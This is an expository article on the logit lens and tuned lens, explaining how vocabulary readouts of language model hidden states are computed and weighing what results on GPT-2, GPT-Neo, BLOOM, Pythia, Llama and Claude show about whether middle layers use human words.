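# Logit lens and tuned lens readouts as evidence that a language model's middle layers use human vocabulary

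## What a vocabulary readout computes, and four claims it is used to support

The logit lens and the tuned lens are methods for inspecting a large language model partway through its computation. A language model turns text into vectors (long lists of numbers), changes them through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and converts the final result into a prediction of the next word. Both lenses apply that conversion early, to the vectors of a middle layer. The result, called a readout, is a ranked list of words and word fragments. For many models and prompts, the list contains recognisable words, sometimes including the name of an intermediate step that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

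Such words look like evidence that a model's middle layers work in human vocabulary, and it is easy to infer from this that the model has inherited human concepts from its training text. Whether that inference is sound depends first on what the conversion computes. The conversion is a small amount of linear algebra.

### From text to hidden states

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model on which the logit lens was first used, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and BLOOM, an open multilingual model, has over 250,000. Rare words take up several tokens. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Colosseum", which Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits into four. A readout from that model therefore has no single entry for the Colosseum, or for any other concept whose name is long or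 unusual.

Inside the model each token becomes a vector. In the largest GPT-2 this vector has 1,600 coordinates, and each of the 48 layers takes in and hands on a vector of that size for every position in the text. The vector at one token position after one layer is a hidden state. Two kinds of component do the work within a layer: attention brings in information from earlier positions (never from later ones), and a small network called a multilayer perceptron transforms the vector at each position by itself. The layer then adds its output to the vector it received, instead of replacing it. This is the residual connection. If h_ℓ is the hidden state that enters layer ℓ and F_ℓ is what the layer computes from it, then

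h_(ℓ+1) = h_ℓ + F_ℓ(h_ℓ)

The final hidden state equals the hidden state at any chosen layer plus everything the later layers add. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it as a shared communication channel that all components read from and write to.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final hidden state by the unembedding matrix, W_U. This matrix has one row per token, and each row is a vector with as many coordinates as the hidden state. The multiplication takes the dot product of the hidden state with every row by multiplying matching coordinates and summing the products. The result is positive when the two vectors point in broadly the same direction and negative when they point in broadly opposite directions. These scores, one per token, are the logits. Softmax turns them into probabilities by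 raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. The model makes such a prediction at every position. To generate text, a program takes a token from the prediction at the last position, appends it to the input and runs the model again.

### Applying the output matrix early

Nothing in the arithmetic ties the unembedding matrix to the last layer. In a blog post of 2020, *interpreting GPT*, a researcher writing as nostalgebraist applied it to GPT-2's intermediate hidden states and found that the resulting tokens often made sense. This is the logit lens:

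softmax(W_U norm(h))

Here h is a hidden state from any layer, W_U is the model's own unembedding matrix, and norm is the normalisation that the model applies before its output step. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) gives a common form of norm as √d · h/‖h‖, where d is the number of coordinates and ‖h‖ is the length of h. This rescales every state to length √d. (Models also learn a scaling factor for each coordinate, which can be folded into W_U.) Dividing the whole vector by one number changes how far apart the tokens' probabilities lie but not the order of the tokens.

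*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) derives the same formula from the residual sum by setting every later update to zero. The logit lens therefore gives the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. In reality, those layers add updates that depend on the state.

The formula also assumes that a middle layer encodes information in the same directions as the last one. Nostalgebraist pointed out that this need not hold. A model could perform exactly the same computation as GPT-2 but have each layer first rotate its vectors arbitrarily. No information would be lost, but the readouts would be gibberish. Nostalgebraist gave two reasons why real models might avoid this. Residual connections make it easy for a layer to leave most of the vector unchanged, and weight decay, a training penalty on large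 weights, favours many small changes over a few big ones. Neither reason guarantees a shared vector space, and *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, lists the assumption of one as the technique's primary limitation. An unreadable layer is therefore weak evidence that words are absent from it.

Two later methods try to correct for how directions change between layers. The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues first passes the hidden state through an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector), trained for each layer so that the readout matches the model's final prediction. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which first multiplies the hidden state by a matrix. This matrix describes the average linear effect that states at that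 layer have on the final layer, at the same position and later ones.

*J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the website of the AI company Hugging Face, shows a logit-lens readout of Gemma-3-4b, a small open model with 34 layers, on the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The lower displayed layers gave tentative continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". After layer 26 "spider" and "legs" appeared, and at layer 29 "eight" appeared. "Spider" is not in the prompt and would be an odd continuation of it, so it looks like an intermediate concept that the model computes on the way to the answer.

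### A vocabulary of four tokens

A toy model with two coordinates and four tokens illustrates the arithmetic. This example omits normalisation and uses the hidden state (1, −2).

| Token | Row of W_U | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 75% |
| cat | (0.8, 0.6) | −0.4 | 18% |
| run | (0, 1) | −2.0 | 4% |
| -ing | (−0.6, 0.8) | −2.2 | 3% |

The readout gives "dog" about 75%. But the squared length of the state is 1² + (−2)² = 5, and the part along "dog" contributes only 1 of that 5. The other 4 comes from the part in the direction (0, −1), for which this vocabulary has no token. Removing the "dog" part leaves (0, −2), and the readout still ranks "dog" first, with 61%, because its logit is zero and the other three are negative.

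The probability of the top token does not measure how much of the state that token explains. Softmax probabilities add up to one for every input, so some token comes first whether the vector encodes a dog, grammatical information or noise. The size of the top probability depends on the gaps between logits. Doubling the state to (2, −4) widens those gaps and raises "dog" to 94%, but its share of the squared length stays at one-fifth. Normalisation removes such differences in length, so both states then give "dog" 59%, and its share is still one-fifth.

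Researchers often compare a readout with the model's final prediction, usually using KL divergence. This is the average log ratio of each token's probability in the first distribution to its probability in the second, weighted by the first distribution. It is zero when the distributions are identical, and is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. The divergence from the toy readout to a uniform guess of 25% per token is 0.91 bits, but it is 1.16 bits in the opposite direction, so KL divergence is not a distance. This asymmetry misled nostalgebraist at first. Measured against the output, GPT-2's states seemed to move far from the input in the very first layer, but the change turned out to be far smaller when measured against the input, as commenters had suggested. A low divergence means only that a readout resembles the final prediction. In the Gemma example, a layer whose readout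 is mostly "spider" would have a high divergence, although "spider" is the interesting finding.

### Four claims

The claim that a middle layer "contains the word *spider*" can mean any of four things: the word can be decoded from the hidden state; the state is stored largely along word directions; the model causally uses those directions; or the concepts behind the words are human concepts, inherited from human text. A word direction is the direction a lens assigns to a token. For the logit lens, it is the token's row in W_U.

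Decodability is the modest claim that a readout can recover certain content, whether or not the model uses it. To support it, a researcher has to decide in advance which word should appear, test many prompts, and show that the word appears more often than on prompts where it should not appear. *J-Space* illustrates the need for these steps with a list containing "spider", which looks convincing because the reader already knows the intended answer. For this claim, the logit lens has an advantage because it has no trained parts of its own, whereas a probe, a classifier that researchers train on labelled hidden states, can learn the task from its labels. Even when the result is clean, decoded tokens represent "at most information recoverable from the activation", according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Lincroft and colleagues also caution that the model may rely on information that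 never appears as a top-ranked token.

The storage claim concerns the whole vector. Rebuilding a hidden state from word directions is too easy to be a test of this claim, because there are so many tokens. GPT-2 has 50,257 word directions in a space of 1,600 dimensions, so one can generally write any vector as a weighted sum of them in countless ways. Even the toy state equals both "dog" minus twice "run" and −0.4 times "cat" minus 2.2 times "-ing", and neither sum shows what the state is about. A meaningful test has to allow only a small number of word directions, with positive weights, and compare how much of the state they rebuild with how much the same number of random directions rebuild. In the toy case, the best such sum is "dog" alone, which accounts for 20% of the state. Gurnee and colleagues ran a decomposition of this kind on Anthropic's Claude models, using Jacobian-lens directions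 and typically at most 25 of them per state. The word directions accounted for no more than 10% of the variance at any layer. This is strong evidence against the storage claim for those models, though *J-Space* rightly warns that variance does not measure information, and a component that accounts for little variance can still matter a great deal.

Whether the model uses a component depends on what later layers respond to. If the next layer of the toy model depends only on the first coordinate, the "dog" component controls everything that follows, despite its one-fifth share. If the next layer depends only on the second coordinate, the same component has no effect, despite its 75%. The readout is identical in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them. The use claim can also be true where the storage claim is false.

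Settling this requires an experiment that changes the content inside a running model and checks whether the later computation changes as predicted. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate the most common method, activation patching, with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the Colosseum prompt again, but replaces one hidden state with the corresponding state from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes to "Paris", the copied state was sufficient to produce that answer in the new context. However, patching replaces the entire vector, including any part not captured by a token. To show that the word direction is responsible, an experiment has to change only the component along that direction and compare the result with that of an equally large change in a random direction.

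These precautions guard against failures that have been observed. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) tested language models on sequences generated by a process that switches between hidden states, so predicting them optimally requires a running estimate of the current state. In one small model, OLMo-2-1B, a probe recovered that estimate accurately, but interventions on it failed entirely, even when they replaced the full residual-stream vector. The model also did poorly on the task, which is consistent with the information being present but unused. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions between what probes can decode and what affects the output in image models that count objects. A probe could recover the count from hidden states in the last layer, but patching those states had no effect on the answer. Patching states in the middle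 layers flipped the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count from them.

A claim that a model uses a representation also has to specify the behaviour it is used for. An exploratory experiment in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) swapped hidden states in the middle of a model's written reasoning, which changed the candidate answer the model mentioned next. The final answer, however, changed in 0.5% of the swapped cases, compared with 0.3% without any intervention. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that an effect on behaviour shows only that a component is causally relevant. Establishing the component's role takes a further experiment, based on predictions about which downstream quantities should change, when they should change, and which should stay the same. They also note that later parts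 of a model can partly compensate for a removed component. The absence of an effect is therefore hard to interpret too.

The inheritance claim goes beyond the model's internals and makes two assertions. The first is that the concept behind the token "dog" resembles the human concept, in that it covers roughly the same cases and supports roughly the same inferences. The readout cannot establish this by itself, because its entries come from a vocabulary built from human text. A model with categories very unlike human ones would also yield human words, just as the toy state yields "dog" even though most of it lies in a direction the vocabulary does not cover. Evidence for the resemblance would have to come from how the model treats borderline cases and from what happens when an experimenter manipulates the concept.

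The other claim is about origin. The rival explanation is that any system that learns to predict the same world ends up with similar categories, with or without human text. Direct evidence on this comes from 19 image classifiers that never saw text and were trained only to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Murphy and Brostow computed a direction for each category the same way the Jacobian lens does for words. For each pairing of a classifier with a language model, they used some of the category names to fit a single rotation between the two models' directions, then tested it on 120 other names. In all 437 pairings, a rotated word direction raised the classifier's score for the matching category. On average, the increase was 23% of that produced by the classifier's own direction, and about two-thirds of it was common to related categories.

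So part of the arrangement of word directions does not depend on training on text, though it may still depend on people. Humans chose the 1,000 categories and labelled the photographs, and when Murphy and Brostow tested image models trained without labels, the match in these directions did not appear. Human categories can enter a model through labels as well as text, so a convincing case for convergence on the world alone would need a model trained without either.

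## Reading the layers with the model's own output matrix

### What GPT-2's layers showed in 2020

For the main example, Nostalgebraist ran the 48-layer GPT-2 on a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper and charted the top token at every second layer for each position. The lowest layers sometimes gave nonsense, such as "Garland". Higher layers gave shallow guesses with the right part of speech or register, then better guesses, which the last layers refined. Some positions skipped one or more of these stages.

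Many of the intermediate guesses were wrong but sensible. After "GPT-3, an", the candidates included "enormous" and "massive". The text continues with "autoregressive", which GPT-2 splits into pieces. After "aut", the early guess was "oreceptor", which would make the neuroscience term "autoreceptor". Later layers settled on the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the early guess was "million" and the final prediction was a comma. The correct word was "billion", which is closer in kind to "million" than to a comma.

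Because the top token is only one of 50,257 entries, nostalgebraist also tracked the rank of the model's final top token at each layer. By the middle layers, this token was usually near the top, even where another token ranked first. The third measure, the KL divergence between each layer's readout and the final prediction, covers the whole distribution. It dropped suddenly at the first layer, then shrank fairly smoothly.

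The sudden drop occurred because the input token disappeared from the top of the list after the first layer and almost never came back. Before that layer, the vector at each position is little more than the input token's entry in the model's table of vectors, and the readout returns that token. Nostalgebraist had expected a gradual change from lower layers that resembled the input to upper layers that resembled the output.

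A token can drop from the top of the list and still be represented in the hidden state. Later layers often ranked the input token in the hundreds or thousands, whereas a random token would rank about 25,000th on average. The first layer is also where attention can start to bring in context, so a large change there is not very surprising.

### Following one word through the layers

Another of nostalgebraist's examples shows what the readout can miss even in a readable model. The text begins "Sometimes, when people say plasma", explains that they mean a state of matter, and continues "Other times, when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicts the obvious next word, "plasma".

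At the second "say", however, "plasma" ranked poorly through the lower and middle layers and reached the top only in the very last ones. At the first "plasma", the word itself kept an unusually good rank across the layers, even though the model's task there is to predict what follows it.

The model probably stores the word at one position, and attention copies it to another near the end. Attention can only read the states that enter its own layer, so if the copying happens late, some earlier position must still encode "plasma" in the late layers, whatever its top tokens are. Nostalgebraist suggested that early layers preserve rare tokens for this purpose, but noted that the fragments "G" and "PT" in the GPT-3 passage were not preserved nearly as well.

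Text that repeated itself exactly gave a similar result. Readouts from the upper half of GPT-2 reflected the repetition, but those from the lower half did not, even after several repeats. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the same behaviour when a model must continue an earlier pattern. The early and middle readouts can be nearly flat, with a specific prediction forming only in the last few layers.

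Most of the words in these examples are candidates for the next token, which GPT-2 is trained to produce. Finding them a few layers early is therefore weaker evidence about its internal vocabulary than finding an intermediate concept, such as "spider" in the Gemma example. Nostalgebraist speculated that GPT mostly "thinks in predictive space", but also expected the states to hold other information that the lens could not show.

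### Why an untrained projection can work

The residual connection makes early readouts plausible because each layer adds to the state instead of rebuilding it. Belrose and colleagues skipped one layer at a time in Pythia-6.9B, an open model with 32 layers. Skipping the first layer badly damaged the model's predictions, but skipping any other had an almost imperceptible effect. Later layers can evidently work with a state that has missed one update, which would be hard to explain if every layer changed the format completely.

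Training also gives the layers a reason to move the state towards a good readout. Let L(h) be the prediction error, or loss, that results from applying the output step directly to a hidden state h. If the updates are small, then approximately

L(h_final) ≈ L(h_i) + Σ F_j(h_j) · ∇L(h_j)

where the sum runs over the layers from i onwards. L(h_i) is the error of the readout at layer i. The gradient ∇L(h_j) points in the direction in which the error rises fastest, so a layer whose update F_j points against it lowers the error. Training reduces the final error, and therefore favours updates of this kind.

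Belrose and colleagues, who took this argument from earlier work on image classifiers, checked it in Pythia-6.9B. In every layer, the cosine between the update and the gradient was negative at least 95% of the time, which means that the updates tended to improve the prediction. (A cosine of −1 means two vectors point in opposite directions, and 0 means they are perpendicular.) The cosines were far larger in size than those of random vectors but never exceeded 0.05, so at most 0.25% of an update's squared length lay along the direction that improves the prediction fastest.

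The third possible reason is weight tying, the use of one matrix for both input and output. GPT-2 has this design. Its states start as rows of the matrix and end in a form that the same matrix can decode, so it is natural to try that matrix on the states in between. A model with separate matrices lacks this link. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) compared the input and output matrices of an untied version of the open model OLMo-1B. The average cosine between a token's input and output vectors was 0.012, so the two were practically unrelated. The best linear map from one matrix to the other raised the average only to 0.574. In such a model, the raw output matrix is unlikely to decode the first states.

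Lopardo and colleagues found that the early layers of a tied model were harder to read than those of an untied one when they corrected each layer with a tuned lens. At the input, the readout of the tied OLMo-1B differed from the final prediction by about 9.2 bits, against 7.0 for the untied version, and the gap narrowed over the following layers. They attribute this to the output side dominating the shared matrix early in training, which leaves the first layers with input vectors suited to output instead. The two OLMo models were trained on different versions of the same dataset, so tying is not the only difference between them. The experiment also measures how well a trained map can correct a layer, not how readable the layer is without one.

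Many large models now use separate input and output matrices, including Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the Qwen3 models with 8 billion or more parameters. The readability of GPT-2's layers is therefore a poor guide to the readability of theirs.

### GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT

The logit lens worked poorly on GPT-Neo, a model much like GPT-2 that the research group EleutherAI built as an open replication of GPT-3. In 2021 nostalgebraist published a notebook that applied the lens to GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters. GPT-2 was reasonably readable at every size. The GPT-Neo models mostly gave extremely unlikely tokens until the last layer, although the larger ones had a few partly readable layers.

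Nostalgebraist then changed the decoder. The original lens skips all the remaining layers, while the new version skips all but the last:

softmax(W_U norm(h + F_last(h)))

Here F_last is the update that the model's final layer computes from the intermediate state h. If a model switches to its output format only at the end, this layer can carry out part of the conversion. Including the last layer helped greatly on some models but was only partly successful on GPT-Neo. Belrose and colleagues charted the readouts as GPT-Neo-2.7B processed the abstract of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. Even with the last layer included, nothing interpretable appeared before layer 21 of 32, whereas a tuned lens recovered plausible predictions from the earlier layers.

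The readouts from GPT-Neo-2.7B also favoured certain tokens regardless of the text. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over many positions and compared the averages with those of the final output. In most layers the difference was 4 to 5 bits, again with the last layer included. For comparison, the difference between the final outputs of a very small Pythia model and one about 75 times larger was 0.0068 bits. A token that ranks high in a GPT-Neo readout may therefore be one that the lens ranks high whatever the text.

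The logit lens failed in another way on BLOOM and OPT-125M, a small model from Meta. In more than half of their layers, the top token was often the input token. In GPT-2's readouts, that token disappears after one layer. The charts for BLOOM's 560-million-parameter version show the lens giving the input token very high probability at many layers and positions. Because these readouts consist of real words, someone who saw only the list for one position could mistake the repeated input token for an inference by the model.

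### Why it can fail

Representational drift is the most general explanation. Belrose and colleagues measured which coordinates of the hidden state vary together at each layer of Pythia-12B. These patterns differed more between layers that were farther apart. Across models, they often changed sharply at the final layer, which would explain why keeping that layer helps. Because the unembedding matrix fits the final layer's pattern, it can decode earlier layers incorrectly.

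A few very large coordinates can distort the readout further. In Pythia-12B, two appeared around layer 4 and dominated the comparison until Belrose and colleagues removed them. Their effect on a readout depends on the normalisation. Suppose a state has 1,600 coordinates, all of size 1, so its length is 40. Raising one coordinate to 200 increases the length to about 204. Rescaling the state to its original length then shrinks the other 1,599 coordinates to about a fifth of their size, although the information in them has not changed. The large coordinate is still about 39, and it raises or lowers each token's score according to that token's entry for that coordinate in the output matrix.

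The typical length of the hidden state also changes with depth. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) found that it grows rapidly through the layers of Llama-3.1-70B. Dividing each state by its length removes uniform growth but does not restore the balance between coordinates. The learned scaling factors suit the last layer's states, so they may exaggerate or suppress the wrong coordinates in earlier ones.

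The logit lens also leaves out whatever the later layers add on average. Belrose and colleagues point out that a model can come to rely on this average as a constant correction. Without it, the output step receives a kind of state that never occurs in normal operation. GPT-Neo may have a related problem in its output matrix. In informal measurements of its smallest version, the token vectors had an average length of 11.4, and a single offset common to all of them had a length of 11. With this much overlap, differences in the vectors' lengths can outweigh differences in meaning when the lens ranks the tokens.

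### What a readable or unreadable layer shows

GPT-2 and GPT-Neo-2.7B are both transformers that predict the next token and use one matrix for input and output. The success of the tuned lens suggests that GPT-Neo's middle layers hold a good deal of information about words, and nothing suggests that they hold less than GPT-2's. The difference in readability is better explained by the coordinates each model uses to store information. So an unreadable layer may still hold information about words, and we cannot use the number of readable layers to judge which of two models relies more on words.

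The same reasoning weakens the positive result. GPT-2's layers are readable partly because its states stay close to the output format, and a model has to output words whatever its earlier layers do. Architecture can explain why a readout contains recognisable tokens, but not why "spider" appears for a question about spiders.

Weight tying does not predict which models will be readable, either. GPT-2 and GPT-Neo-2.7B both tie their weights but give opposite results. Llama-3.1-70B has separate input and output matrices, yet its readouts approach its final prediction over the second half of the network.

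### Which layers of current models are readable

Csordás and colleagues compared each layer's readout in Llama-3.1-70B with the final prediction on ten school mathematics problems. Around the middle of the network, the KL divergence between the two began to fall and their top five tokens began to overlap. They also skipped individual layers at earlier positions in a text and measured the effect on later positions. The effect was large for layers in the first half and very small for those in the second half, apart from a few at the very top. The layers that agree best with the output thus seem to refine the current prediction, while most of the computation that later positions depend on happens in layers where agreement is poor.

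In the Qwen2.5 models, agreement comes much later. In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) looked for the first layer at which more than 30% of the top five tokens matched the final five. Across versions with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this happened between 86% and 97% of the way through the network. In the 64-layer base model, it happened at the 60th layer on school mathematics problems. These figures are not directly comparable with the Llama result, which describes where the overlap starts to rise rather than where it passes a threshold.

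Measures of this kind can also be erratic. Hu, Zhou and Zhang used a second criterion, the layer at which the KL divergence falls below half its maximum. One small model met it at the second of its 28 layers on the school problems, but at the 25th on competition mathematics. They acknowledge this instability. Under both criteria, a layer like the "spider" one in Gemma would also count as a failure.

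Answers also do not always emerge gradually, the way they seemed to in GPT-2. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tracked the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. In the four models plotted in detail, both kinds of answer had low probability in the early layers, then began to spike at the same layer. The paper also tested DoLa, a method meant to make models more factual by favouring tokens whose probability has risen between an early readout and the final one. On the simplest TruthfulQA score, DoLa improved two of ten models, left five unchanged and made three worse. If knowledge built up steadily across readable layers, DoLa should have helped more of them.

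*LogitLens4LLMs* (2025) gives a more favourable example. It extends the logit lens to Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1 and includes a chart for a task with several steps, interpreting layers 5 to 15 as establishing the general meaning and layers 20 to 30 as settling on exact words. This is only one illustration, and larger comparisons are less encouraging about the middle of the network. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), raw decoding was readable at the ends of the network but only about 5% to 8% accurate in the middle layers, against 30% to 36% with a trained map. When the model completed a pattern with "worst", the opposite of "best", the relevant steps were readable with the raw lens only from layer 9, and with the trained map six layers earlier.

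Researchers now often avoid the lower layers or choose another lens. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, restricts its logit-lens analysis to the last ten layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) uses the tuned lens because projecting intermediate states directly can be unreliable. The problem extends beyond small open models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also reports uninterpretable logit-lens readouts in earlier layers, and even its own Jacobian lens gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network.

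*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) tests the method on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known quirk, such as a preference for Italian food. At layer 7, near the middle of these models, the relevant words rose above the noise level in only one variant, which had a quirk about military submarines, and only when the lens was applied to the difference between the trained model's states and the original's. Later layers often gave much better results. But for the Italian-food quirk, steering, which adds a vector to the hidden state and examines the text the model then writes, worked considerably better at the middle layer, where the output matrix did not reveal the quirk, than at later ones.

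## Readouts trained to match the model's final prediction

Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to recover words from layers that the output matrix decodes badly by itself. It is meant to correct two faults of the logit lens, which treats every layer as if it used the same directions and leaves out what the skipped layers add on average.

### The map and its training

The tuned lens adjusts the hidden state h before the model's usual output step:

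softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓ h + b_ℓ))

Each layer ℓ has its own matrix A_ℓ and constant vector b_ℓ, which together form a "translator". The matrix can rotate and stretch the state to undo a change in the directions that layers use to store information. Suppose a layer of the four-token toy model stores in its second coordinate what the last layer stores in its first. Under the logit lens, the state (0, 2) gives "run". A matrix that swaps the coordinates turns it into (2, 0), which gives "dog". The constant vector accounts for the later layers' average updates.

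Training leaves the output matrix unchanged. In the largest GPT-2, A_ℓ has 1,600 × 1,600 entries, or about 2.6 million, whereas learning a new output matrix for each layer would require about 80 million entries per layer. Belrose and colleagues found that learning a new output matrix took considerably more training and often gave worse predictions.

The language model itself does not change during training. At each position in the training text, the procedure compares the readout with the model's final prediction p and adjusts the translator to reduce the average of

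KL(p ‖ readout)

The translators are trained to match the model's whole final distribution rather than to predict the token that actually came next in the text. Belrose and colleagues chose this target so that training would not reward the translators for learning things the model had not learned, a known problem with probes.

They trained the translators on held-out text from each model's own training data where they could, and used the Pile, a large public text collection, for GPT-2 and BLOOM. Each translator initially left the state unchanged. Training ran for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or about 66 million tokens in total. Training a full set of translators took less than an hour on one machine with eight GPUs.

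### Gains over the logit lens

The usual measure of success is perplexity, which is e raised to the average prediction error. A model that always spread its probability evenly over 20 tokens, one of them correct, would have a perplexity of 20. Belrose and colleagues tested both lenses on a separate sample of 16.4 million tokens, using models of up to 20 billion parameters. The tuned lens had much lower perplexity than the logit lens across the model families they tested. On the smallest BLOOM model, it kept this advantage whether or not the readout included the model's last layer, so the translator corrects something that this layer does not.

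In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the tuned lens also largely removed the logit lens's bias towards certain tokens.

Translators also worked on layers and models they were not trained on. In Pythia-12B, a translator for one layer usually decoded neighbouring layers with only a modest loss. Translators trained on LLaMA-13B also worked on Vicuna-13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, and increased the divergence from Vicuna's final output by at most 0.3 bits per byte. This suggests that translators capture stable features of how a model arranges information, rather than accidents of one layer or one training run.

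### Do the lens and the model depend on the same directions?

A decoder can predict well from features that the model never uses. Belrose and colleagues checked for this by finding the directions the tuned lens depends on most and removing them from the model.

They measured a direction's influence by replacing the hidden state's component along that direction with its average over a dataset, then calculating the KL divergence between the lens's outputs before and after. They used the average because setting the component to zero could create a state unlike any the model normally produces. They searched for the most influential direction, then repeatedly for the most influential one perpendicular to those already found. They then removed each direction from the running model at every position and measured the change in its final output.

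At layer 18 of the 24-layer Pythia-410M, the directions' effects on the lens and on the model's output had a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean an identical order. No direction had a large effect on the lens but a small effect on the model. However, even directions that hardly affected the lens changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits.

Belrose and colleagues also tested whether an intervention changes the lens's output and the model's output in the same way. In Pythia-160M, they replaced the hidden state's components along the ten most influential directions with those from a randomly chosen text. The two outputs changed more similarly at later layers, and at every layer the match was somewhat closer for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

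These results are good evidence that the tuned lens reads features the model uses. But the experiments searched for any influential direction and did not test the directions that the lens assigns to particular words, so they do not show that the model uses the lens's "spider" direction when "spider" appears in a readout.

### What the training favours

The training objective also determines what an ideal tuned lens would return. Different texts can produce nearly the same hidden state at one position and still lead to different predictions, because later layers bring in information from other positions. If the lens could take any form, the average divergence would be smallest when the readout for a state h equalled the average final prediction over all the texts that produce h:

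ideal readout(token | h) = E[p(token) | h]

An affine map can only approximate this, but the formula still shows which words the training favours. Suppose a middle state encodes "Mars" and also that the answer will be a colour. Suppose too that, for such states in the training text, the model's final predictions average 40% for "red", 20% for "blue" and almost nothing for "Mars". The ideal readout then gives "red" 40% and "Mars" almost nothing, however clearly the state encodes "Mars", and even if the model has not yet computed that the answer is red.

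Training the translator on the model's final predictions keeps it from learning knowledge that the model lacks, but not knowledge that the model applies only in later layers, because those predictions already reflect it. If the association between Mars and red is common enough in the training text, the translator can itself learn to turn the direction for "Mars" into the direction for "red". *Understanding AI from the Inside* likewise describes the tuned lens as designed to show what the model is likely to predict rather than what it is computing.

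The formula also explains the low bias. Averaged over all text, the ideal readouts equal the average final prediction, so an ideal lens has no bias at any layer. A lens that returned the average final prediction every time, regardless of the hidden state, would also have no bias. So low bias is an improvement, but it is not evidence that a layer contains the words in its readout.

### A constant correction in the early layers

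In the early layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens comes close to this uninformative case. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues compared the tuned lens's word directions with the logit lens's at 25 evenly spaced layers, renumbered from 0 to 100. From layer 0 to layer 33, the two lenses' directions for the same token had an average cosine of about 0.9, but their readouts differed greatly.

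Nearly all of this difference came from the constant vector. When Gurnee and colleagues removed it, the KL divergence between the two lenses' readouts fell to almost zero. The matrix was therefore close to the identity, which leaves every vector unchanged, and the tuned lens predicted better only because it added the same vector to every state.

A constant correction can determine the top word. In the toy model, the states (1, −2) and (2, 0) both give "dog", but adding (0, 5) to each makes both give "run". The second readout looks as definite as the first, although "run" comes from the correction.

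Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the trained lens does not use its input in these layers. More exactly, the part of its readout that depends on the input is the same as in the logit lens and is mostly noise. Its improvement over the logit lens comes from information about text in general.

The early layers may still contain information that a matrix could decode. Belrose and colleagues start each matrix at the identity, and if the lens for Sonnet 4.5 started there too, a matrix that brought only small gains might have stayed close to the identity. But for this model, a word that appears in an early tuned-lens readout and not in the logit-lens readout is weak evidence about the particular text.

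### Very frequent tokens

The best prediction that ignores the input is the overall frequency of each token, and early tuned-lens readouts in other models look much like this. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta and colleagues gave four open models the beginnings of English Wikipedia passages and recorded the top token at each layer. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top token was one of the ten most frequent tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with about 33% in the final predictions. About 80% of these early frequent tokens had been replaced by a different token by the last layer.

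Gupta and colleagues interpret this as statistical guessing, in which the model's best strategy is to predict common words before it has gathered much context and revise them in later layers. Alternatively, the model may not be guessing at all. The early state may contain little that an affine map can turn into a specific prediction, so the decoder falls back on the word frequencies it learned in training.

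One of the paper's arguments against decoder bias as the explanation is that the procedure trains every layer's translator on the same objective, so a bias in the decoder should appear at all depths, whereas frequent tokens dominate only the early readouts. But a decoder that falls back on token frequencies when the hidden state gives it little information would produce the same pattern, because later states support more specific predictions.

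Gupta and colleagues also averaged each token's probability over many inputs and found that the tuned lens's averages matched the final layer's, even in early layers. This shows that the lens does not give common tokens too much probability overall. The result cannot distinguish between the two readings, because a decoder that always returned the final layer's average prediction would also match perfectly.

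In their most direct test, they cut the contribution of "the" to the training objective by a factor of 1,000, so that it counted about as much as a far rarer token. "The" was still the second most frequent top token in the early readouts, so its weight in the objective does not explain the result. But the other common tokens kept their full weight. If their directions in the output matrix overlap with that of "the", a correction that raises them may also raise "the".

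The early readouts also vary somewhat with the input. Ten tokens make up about a third of Pythia's final predictions, so always guessing the same one would probably match the final prediction less often than the frequent tokens in the early readouts did, which was 20% of the time. A quarter of the first-layer readouts also had some other token on top. This much information could come from the current word alone, since "of", for example, is often followed by "the".

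The evidence therefore supports only the conclusion that an affine decoder can use early states to predict the model's final output slightly better than a guess based on general token frequencies. To show that the model itself predicts "the" in its early layers, an experimenter would have to remove the component that the decoder reads as "the" from an early state and find that later layers depended on it.

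This uncertainty affects another of the paper's results. When the model's final prediction was a determiner, such as "the", that token first reached the top of the readout around layer 5 on average in both Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, while nouns and verbs took until about layer 20. Gupta and colleagues conclude that models use fewer layers for easier words. That may be true, but a decoder that defaults to frequent tokens will also match the final prediction early whenever that prediction is a frequent token.

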